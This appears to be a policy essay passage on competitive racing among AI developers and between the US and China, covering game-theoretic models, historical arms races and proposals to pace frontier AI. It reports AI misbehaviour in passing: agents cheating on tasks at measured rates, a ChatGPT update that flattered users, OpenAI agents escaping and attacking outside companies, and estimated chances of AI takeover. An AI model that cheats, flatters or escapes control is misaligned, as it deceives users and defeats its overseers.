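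Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma could both stay safe if each promised to be careful as long as the other was, and each could check on the other. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Promises that depend on strong evidence about rivals may therefore seldom apply, even if the rivals are being careful.

The clauses are better evidence than the leaks in one respect, because the companies wrote them and gave their reasons. They show that competition has already changed what OpenAI and Anthropic are willing to promise, but not that either company has yet trained or released a model with weaker safeguards because a rival did.

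### Rushed science

Structural biology provides a better measurement of how racing affects quality. Biologists get most of the credit for working out a protein's three-dimensional structure if they publish it first. They deposit the structure in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, along with measures of how good the work is. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records in *Race to the Bottom*.

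They estimated how much attention each protein structure was likely to attract, using only what scientists knew beforehand. The more promising structures drew more competing teams, which finished faster and did poorer work. Important proteins may be harder to study, but difficulty alone wouldn't explain why the pattern was weaker among scientists in publicly funded consortia, whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

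Hill and Stein estimate that improving poor protein structures has cost $1.5 billion or more since the Protein Data Bank began in 1971. The most important structures were the most rushed, which is a worrying precedent for AI. But another team can replace a bad protein structure with a better one, and the first team's haste endangers nobody.

The same two economists also found that teams that came second in a race received about a fifth fewer citations than the winners, a smaller loss than one might expect. AI companies that are a few months behind also keep plenty of customers, so for ordinary products the advantage of being first is smaller than a winner-takes-all model assumes. That model may still be right for superintelligence, if the first company to build it could stop the others from catching up.

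### When customers can see the quality

Competition often improves quality when buyers notice differences in quality and can go elsewhere. The economist David Matsa found that when Walmart opened nearby, large supermarket chains cut the share of products that were out of stock by about a third. Martin Gaynor and colleagues studied a 2006 reform that let English patients choose their hospital while the government fixed the prices. They found that death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition.

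Competition can weaken safety checks when the harm falls on people other than the customer. In vehicle emissions testing, drivers want lenient tests, but other people breathe the fumes. Victor Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million emissions tests in New York State and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Garages that failed a car were also more likely to lose the customer if there was another garage close by.

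A developer can win customers by making its models more reliable, because businesses don't want an agent that deletes their files or lies about finishing a job. Investors can also punish mistakes. In February 2023, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day after an advertisement showed its new chatbot, Bard, getting an astronomy fact wrong. Competition had helped cause the mistake, because Google had hurried Bard out in response to ChatGPT.

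Customers don't always want what is good for them, though. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but trials with users had gone well, and the pressure to please users helped get the update released. Users then complained and shared absurd examples of the model's praise, which led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days.

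They could do so because the fault was visible in a released product. A customer can't see whether a developer has checked a model for signs that it might escape during training, or how closely the developer monitors the agents its own staff use. If those precautions failed, any single customer would also suffer only a small part of the harm. Competition for customers therefore gives developers much more reason to fix annoying faults than to guard against a small chance of disaster.

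### Different companies under the same pressure

Competing developers' models differ widely in how badly they behave, which is evidence that competition doesn't force every developer to the lowest standard. Gray Swan, a security startup, tested how often AI agents cheat on tasks and published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in 50.9%.

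Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the worst score, at 62.8%. Two models from one company can therefore differ more than the leading models of rival companies do. Developers' choices about what to train for, and how well they carry them out, must matter a great deal alongside the pressure they are under.

The tests can't show whether all these models would cheat less if developers weren't competing. They also concern released models and a kind of misconduct that customers have reason to dislike, so a developer could do very well on them and still be careless about internal deployment.

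Anthropic's decisions in November 2026 are harder to fit into the simplest race models. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also put off training its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the level of danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back.

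A company in the prisoner's dilemma above would never delay training on its own, but one playing chicken might. Anthropic delayed training only briefly, so it may have expected to lose little. In Gan's model, when one company holds back, its rivals slow down somewhat too, but in early December it was too soon to tell whether OpenAI or Google would.

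## Does a rival's speed justify one's own?

Competition explains why developers hurry, but many of them also say that hurrying is right. If they slowed down, they argue, somebody more dangerous would build powerful AI first. That somebody is usually China. The argument depends on five claims:

- The rival will build powerful AI whatever the developer does.
- The outcome would be worse if the rival controlled it.
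- Going faster makes it less likely that the rival gets there first.
- Going faster removes more danger than it adds.
- No safer way of dealing with the rival would work as well.

These claims are mostly about training stronger models and using them inside the company to speed up research, because that is how a developer gets ahead. A company needs further reasons to release a model to the public.

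### The case for staying ahead of China

In the November 2026 essay that announced Anthropic's delay in training, Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) sets out the argument in detail. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, a limit that powerful AI could remove. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring. China's army is also buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. If a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

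Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results by 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

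The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", as quoted in *Against racing to AGI*.

The evidence about repression is strong because it describes what the Chinese government already does. The evidence about carelessness is narrower. It mostly concerns how easily people can misuse released models, and is little help in judging whether a Chinese company would be more likely to lose control of a much stronger model during training. Anthropic also stands to gain if Washington keeps chips from its Chinese competitors. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

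Even if everything Anthropic writes about China is true, it gives one American company no reason to race another. To justify racing Anthropic, OpenAI would have to show that the world would be much worse off if Anthropic built powerful AI first. That is hard to show because the two companies use similar methods and are under the same government.

### Rivals that turned out to be far behind

People have been wrong before about how close a rival was, most famously about Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the following August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Germany had excellent physicists and started a uranium project in 1939, so the fear of a German bomb was reasonable.

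By the summer of 1942, however, German officials had decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, just as the United States was starting one. The Allies learned this only in late 1944, when an intelligence mission captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the American project around that time because his reason for joining no longer applied. Almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested the first bomb in July.

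The decision to start is hard to fault, because nobody outside Germany knew what German officials would decide, and coming second could have been disastrous. The later decisions are more open to criticism, since the work continued after Germany had dropped out.

The "missile gap" is a worse example for advocates of racing. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence officials predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to lower the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think there were about four, far fewer than the United States had. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force until it drew level around 1970, and American fear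 of a gap may have contributed to that expansion.

The hydrogen bomb, by contrast, is a case in which one side's restraint might not have stopped the other. In October 1949 a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised against developing it, but President Truman went ahead a few months later. Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way.

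Three famous cases can't show how often rivals really are racing. But in each case the Americans could investigate whether the other side was racing, and they sometimes found out in time to change course. A developer that cites China as its reason for speed should be able to say what evidence about China would make it slow down.

### What China wants and how far behind it is

In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, looked for signs that China was racing to build AGI. *Against racing to AGI* reports that he found none in public statements or in the available evidence on investment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China doesn't yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first.

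Anthropic reads China differently, noting that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips and wants to lead the world in AI. Both readings could be right, because a government can want AI in its factories, army and police stations without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. A secret programme would also leave few public traces, as the Allies' uncertainty about Germany shows.

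Estimates of the American lead over China vary with what people measure. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that US models were "at least several months" ahead. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped.

The gap in computing power is much larger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, produces 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

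Chinese companies have stayed closer than those figures suggest, partly by using American technology. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. Chinese developers also use thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from American companies' AI models and train their own models on them, a practice known as distillation.

China will probably build very powerful AI at some point even if American companies slow down, but the date depends partly on what those companies do. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing development in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and worse methods to steal.

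### Whether the winner would be in control

The claim that the outcome would be worse in China's hands assumes that whoever builds the AI will control it. If a superintelligent system escapes human control, the nationality of its developer hardly matters. Rendall and colleagues think this risk distinguishes an AI race from earlier arms races. Each side could still be overtaken or drawn into a war, but both could also lose to the AI they were building. The claim is therefore most persuasive to people who are fairly optimistic that developers will keep control.

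The argument also assumes that a small lead would bring great power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to make those irrelevant, nobody should assume that the United States would still control it.

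Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related point in *Against racing to AGI*. A country with AI from the far future might easily defeat one with only today's systems, but a lead of one generation might not be enough to dominate a rival. A lead of many generations is hard to build up when rivals can copy or steal the technology. An intelligence explosion could create such a lead quickly, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI.

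Anthropic itself rejects the idea that the AI race has a finish line and describes an "ongoing contest for advantage". If that is right, a country that falls a few months behind can still recover. Anthropic's worries about repression and cyberattacks would remain, but they would not justify taking whatever risks are needed to come first.

### Whether speed keeps the rival behind

A developer gains no lead over a rival that can steal its work. *Against racing to AGI* describes five levels of security, the highest of which would protect a company's models from the most determined efforts of a major state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. Until that changes, a company that rushes to train a stronger model may be training it for China as well. Parrack argues for slowing down partly because it would give companies time to improve their security.

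Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a small payoff table to show why it matters that rivals also react. Higher numbers are better for the country making the choice.

| Its choice | Rival's choice | Payoffs as advocates of racing see them | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's corrected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Hold back | Race | 0 | 0 |
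| Race | Race | 2 | 1 |

They lower the payoff for both countries racing, because a race is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone, because the winner might not dominate anyone. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But the corrections alone don't defeat the case for racing, because it still never does worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, either choice yields 3, and if the rival races, racing yields 1 while holding back yields 0.

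Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument works if holding back makes the rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival will certainly race if the country does, and will race with probability p if it doesn't. Racing is then worth 1 and holding back is worth 3(1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is below two-thirds. They warn that only the order of their numbers means much, so the two-thirds is an illustration. They add that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, the payoff when both race could fall below zero, which is the payoff for holding back while the rival races. Holding back would then be better even against a rival certain to race.

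Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that merely talking about a race can be dangerous. Even if neither government had been racing before, such talk can lead each to see the other as an enemy who will never cooperate, and make both impatient with safety work. Sakharov's view of Stalin is a reason not to rely too heavily on this warning, since some governments would press on whatever anybody said.

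In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. A country has a strong reason to race only if superintelligence would let the winner dominate everyone else. But if governments believe that, the country that is losing has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. Racing would also leave less time to keep the system under control, and whoever did control it might be able to overpower democratic institutions at home. They conclude that the two countries face a problem of trust, since each would prefer to hold back if it could be confident that the other would too.

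Rendall and colleagues are less sure about war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which should make either reluctant to attack. But nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might think they could win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over even without an AI race.

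### Weighing the danger removed against the danger added

Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, and a world in which the rival gets there first without a catastrophe counts as a loss of w. Someone who thinks the rival's victory would be half as bad as human extinction sets w at 0.5. Let q₀ be the chance of that victory if the developer is careful, and q₁ the chance if it hurries. Let c₀ and c₁ be the chances of a catastrophe, whoever causes it, in the same two cases. Hurrying is worth it if

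(q₀ − q₁) × w > c₁ − c₀

The left side is the danger that hurrying removes, and the right side is the danger it adds. The table uses invented numbers, with w at 0.5. In every row, hurrying raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 15%, which adds 0.05.

| Situation | Rival's chance of winning, careful → hurrying | Danger removed | Is hurrying worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is close behind | 50% → 20% | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 | Yes |
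| The rival is far behind | 15% → 10% | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 | No |
| The rival is close behind but speeds up in response | 50% → 45% | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 | No |

When the rival is close and doesn't react, hurrying is worth it for anyone who sets w above one-sixth. When the rival is far behind, hurrying is worth it only if the rival's victory would be worse than human extinction. Two people who agree about how bad Chinese superintelligence would be can therefore disagree about racing because one thinks China is three months behind and the other thinks two years.

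A rival's carelessness strengthens the case for speed. If China would probably cause a catastrophe and the United States probably wouldn't, the United States could lower the overall chance of one by hurrying, and the argument for speed would easily succeed. Anthropic's evidence about Chinese safety practices matters for this reason, but it doesn't yet show a difference that large.

The AI Futures Project gives less arbitrary numbers, though only as an example. It puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75% if American developers go at full speed and about 40% under strict safety rules that still keep them ahead of China. Going at full speed therefore raises the chance of a takeover by about 35 percentage points, and it barely reduces the danger of China winning, because China doesn't win in either case.

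Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons why hurrying adds danger even for a company that cares about safety. First, if each generation of models arrives twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study it and use it in safety work before a stronger one replaces it. Second, much of that work consists of tests for when a developer should stop, which are of little use to a company that has decided it can't.

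The value of w is a moral judgement, and earlier scientists sometimes made it differently from today's racers. The physicist Arthur Compton set w far below 1, even though he was at war with a country he believed might be ahead. In his memoir, he recalled discussing in 1942 whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis", he wrote, than to risk ending humanity. Calculations then showed that the fire could not spread. The writer Pearl Buck later reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded about three in a million, but the physicist Hans Bethe denied that anyone had used such a figure.

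### Justification and excuse

"If I don't do it, someone else will" is an old defence, which the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else would do it anyway. Glover took the defence seriously, since a person who cares about results can't ignore what will happen if she refuses. But he thought people who use it often overlook side effects, such as the example they set for others.

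The defence works best for someone who is easy to replace. An engineer who leaves a frontier developer will probably be replaced within months. The developer itself is much harder to replace, because very few companies can train such models. If one of them stopped, the others would take many of its customers and some of its staff, but they would have one fewer competitor to fear and fewer ideas to copy. If a careful engineer's replacement would be more reckless, she has a reason to stay, provided she can influence what the company does.

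Glover also imagined a hundred bandits who each steal a villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Troubled by the harm they have done, they return the next week and each take one bean from every villager. No bandit has now made a noticeable difference to anybody, yet the villagers are just as hungry. An AI company can similarly say, perhaps truthfully, that the race would continue if it dropped out, even though the race would end if every company did.

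In 1956, the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished between justifying an act and excusing it. People justify an act when they accept responsibility for it but deny that it was wrong, and excuse it when they admit that it was wrong, or at least unfortunate, but deny full responsibility. Amodei offers a justification when he argues that the world is better off with Anthropic in the race. The staff who signed the pacing petition come closer to an excuse, since they think the race is too fast and say that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone.

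An excuse of this kind is believable only if whoever makes it is trying to remove the pressure. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint should call the police afterwards. A company that says its rivals force it to hurry should support rules that would bind it and its rivals, and one that lobbies against such rules has lost much of its excuse. It could still be justified in hurrying, but it would need to show that all five claims about the rival are true.

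### Racing to the top

Amodei's justification rests partly on China, but he also hopes for a race to the top, in which companies copy one another's safer practices. He says this means showing that careful development is possible and commercially attractive, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and may have to match its practices to compete for staff. When a recruit says she chose Anthropic because of some good practice, Amodei asks her to tell the companies she turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

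Some outside evidence suggests that safety practices spread between companies. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had asked developers for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause. Companies can also copy each other's loopholes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened their promises, explicitly citing what rivals might do.

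Amodei admits "a real tension" in the idea, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic has made mistakes but that its record supports the strategy overall. He says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also points to Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works to some extent from second place. A company could then publish the same safety methods and recruit the same people without training the most capable model. Amodei says in a footnote that this wouldn't work quite as well.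 The question is whether the extra influence from being first is worth the extra speed, and nobody outside the companies has measured either.

The hope also barely applies to Chinese developers. They may copy a published safety method, but they don't compete with Anthropic for many of the same recruits or face the same journalists or customers.

### Other ways to stay ahead

A country that wants to stop a rival from building powerful AI first can slow the rival down instead of speeding itself up. Anthropic wants the United States to stop chip smuggling, prevent Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries, and act against distillation. It thinks these steps could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Better security at American companies would also help. None of these measures requires anyone to train a more dangerous model. They may make a rival more aggressive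 if it sees itself falling permanently behind, but getting ahead by speeding up carries the same risk.

States could also deter one another. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a system called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each country would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* supports studying this but leaves open whether it would help. Sabotaging data centres can't stop researchers from finding more efficient methods, and if cyberattacks failed, a government might turn to missiles. International agreements would be safer if each side could check that the other was complying.

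### Spending the lead on safety

The strongest version of the competition argument supports staying ahead, which doesn't always require going as fast as possible. A developer with a year's lead can slow down for most of a year and still finish first.

Parrack thinks the United States has room to do this because its main advantage is in computing power. One leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, so it could match that company's research effort with less than a third of its own and use the rest for safety, security or customers. He adds that slowing down may lose less time than it seems. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. He acknowledges that China might pool its computing power in one project while American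 companies keep theirs separate.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how much safety a lead could buy. The calculation starts from the same AI Futures Project scenario as Gan's race model, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The leader can afford to reach each stage up to 12 months late without being overtaken. Gan's plan has two stages:

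- For the first 12 months, the developer stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research.
- It then follows its original development schedule, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it needs only an eighth of it for this work instead of half. It puts the other seven-eighths into safety research.

The developer finishes after 30 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%.

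This result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan starts by assuming that a month of research using the usual 5% of computing power removes 8.3% of all later danger. This rate reproduces the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict rules could cut the risk to about 40%. The 8% risk estimate assumes that research is only 0.69 times as productive as this starting rate. At the full rate, the risk falls to 2%.

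If research is much less productive, a year isn't enough. Gan limits the monthly risk from all companies together to about 4.9%. Without safety research, the risk from the most capable model would be 57 times that limit, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. Even if research gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them together take 17.2 months. Only 30 months are available, so no plan can stay under the limit if research is less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2/30).

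Gan's formulas also show what happens with a shorter lead. In this table, 1 is the starting rate of productivity.

| Months of delay the lead allows | Least productivity any plan needs | Productivity Gan's plan needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

A four-month lead would therefore leave no margin for setbacks. Theft could shorten the lead without anyone noticing, and Gan doesn't model the rival's response. The plan also depends on lessons from today's models still applying to much stronger ones. If half of those lessons became useless along the way, research would have to be more productive than its starting rate for the plan to work, even with a year's lead.

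No company would choose Gan's plan, because customers would get no service for 30 months. A less disruptive version would start with 7.5 months of safety research and then give customers about 39% of the computing power. Over five years, customers would lose only 4.1% of the service's value. The remaining risk would be 8% if research progresses at the starting rate, but this version has no margin for error.

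Slowing down doesn't help much by itself. If safety research achieved nothing, strict limits on research computing would raise the risk in Gan's scenario by 5.4 percentage points, because people would use each dangerous model for longer. A lead is valuable because a developer can use it for safety work, but a developer that develops at full speed to the end never uses it that way.

People who accept all this still disagree about whether a year is enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk without giving up the American lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead. He would pause AI research and try hard to negotiate with China. If China were determined to race anyway, he would go "as slowly as possible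 without losing". His colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would gain about a year, which they also think probably isn't enough.

### Staying ahead without a public release

A developer can also stay ahead without releasing its best model. A lead in capability comes from training and internal research, while a public release lets rivals distil the model by training their own on its outputs. In this respect, competition with China is a reason to hold models back.

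Anthropic would object that a lead in the laboratory isn't enough. A country that uses slightly weaker models throughout its economy and army could end up stronger than one that has better models but doesn't release them, and sales also pay for chips. But a developer can sell its older models while it tests the newest one, and share the newest one selectively. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos before any general release. In one month, the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs than they had fixed in all of 2025.

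## Attempts to slow AI development together

A company rarely slows down for long while its rivals keep going. Competitors who want to slow down together need a limit they all accept, a way to check that everyone keeps to it, and a penalty for breaking it.

Inspections and fines can partly replace each other. In the earlier example of two companies racing for a prize worth 100, where each would lose 200 in a catastrophe, a company gained 7 by going fast while its rival was careful. Suppose both promise to be careful, and inspectors have a probability d of catching a company that breaks its promise, which then pays a fine F. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once d × F is more than 7. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a fine of 15 is enough. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to be above 70, and if they catch nobody, no fine is large enough to deter cheating.

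Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes three kinds of limit. Input limits cap the resources that go into AI development, safety gates require a model to pass a test before development continues, and speed limits cap progress over a given time. Input limits are popular because computing power is easy to measure, but Leicht thinks companies could game them fairly easily, for instance by describing capabilities research as safety work. Safety gates need a test that everyone trusts, and researchers don't yet have one for the most dangerous behaviour.

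### The biologists who stopped

The best-known case of scientists slowing down together is the pause on recombinant DNA. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

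About 140 scientists then met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with rules. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required stricter containment, including the use of weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed that nobody should yet do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the rules into guidelines in 1976, and a scientist who broke them could lose federal funding. Over the next few years the work proved safer than many had feared, and the agency relaxed the guidelines.

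The Asilomar conference quickly led to limits on recombinant DNA research, and penalties for breaking them soon followed. Checks on compliance were weaker and depended mostly on universities and colleagues. In 1977 it emerged that a San Francisco team working on the insulin gene had used a piece of carrier DNA before the National Institutes of Health had certified it.

AI developers would find it harder to pause than the biologists did. Most of the biologists worked at universities and relied on public grants, so a single agency could punish them for breaking the pause, and few had investors waiting for a product. The pause lasted seven months and did not affect most of biology. Frontier AI developers have raised enormous sums on the promise of stronger models, and their governments regard AI as a source of military power. Not all states followed the biologists' example. The Soviet Union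 had signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but secretly built a large weapons programme that used the new genetic methods. Western governments knew little about its scale until a scientist defected in 1989.

In one respect, AI is easier to control than recombinant DNA research, which a few people could do with ordinary equipment. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

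### What the AI companies' employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, employees of several AI companies published the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI. Pacing means slowing gains in capability, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up.

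The petition doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said they wanted the option to slow down later rather than a pause. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

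A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a rough count by company, made that evening with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
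|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

About 96% of the staff in this count had not signed, though many of them don't work on frontier models and the petition had been public for less than a day. An unusually large share of the signatories are senior, so the signatures are better evidence of opinion among research leaders than among employees in general. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition as companies.

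Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the wording was much too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, somebody would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a statement by praising the commutes it could provide. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought that many signatories would not have signed a more strongly worded statement, especially one that used the word "stop".

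### Three objections to the petition

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects the main criticisms of the petition. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The signatories call for an international effort because no country wants to slow down alone. That answers the charge that they want America to stop while China continues, but it gives no evidence that China would agree to anything. Without a deal, the United States could still use part of its lead to slow down for a limited time.

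Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said more bluntly, "It is their company. They could just stop." Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, so companies want neutral rules that bind all of them at once. Lawfare adds that each developer may believe it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should keep going. Most of the signatories also don't run a company, but Amodei does. Four months later, Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for anyone, so Sinofsky was at least partly right.

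The remaining charge is that established companies want rules that would keep out competitors. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replies that he signed the petition because he agreed with it, and that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. This is believable, but sincere people can still support a rule that makes them richer. Whether established companies would gain depends on the kind of limit, which the petition doesn't specify. A ban on training models above a certain capability would stop the leaders first and let others catch up, while a limit on how fast anyone may improve would tend to keep the leaders in front.

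### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a plan. He thought the pause that campaigners had requested in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the weak models of that time to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

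His three steps need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
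3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Karpf reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably to the plan. A week earlier, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws had asked for faster action, calling on all frontier developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026).

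The second step leaves China out, and the Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies cannot govern risks on the scale Amodei describes. The institute proposes starting a United Nations process on verification and giving a body with wider legitimacy the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. That would take much longer to arrange than an agreement among a few American companies.

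### Evaluators at the next desk

Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf replies that those supervisors have power only because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose large fines. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn, he expects many to apply for jobs at the company they are checking.

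Anthropic and OpenAI have published more details since Karpf wrote. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have this kind of access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four may publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

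These arrangements answer part of Karpf's criticism, because a company that can't veto a bad report has given up some control. But no law requires the companies to continue them. The arrangements also provide only a way to check what companies do, with no shared limit on them and no penalty for exceeding one.

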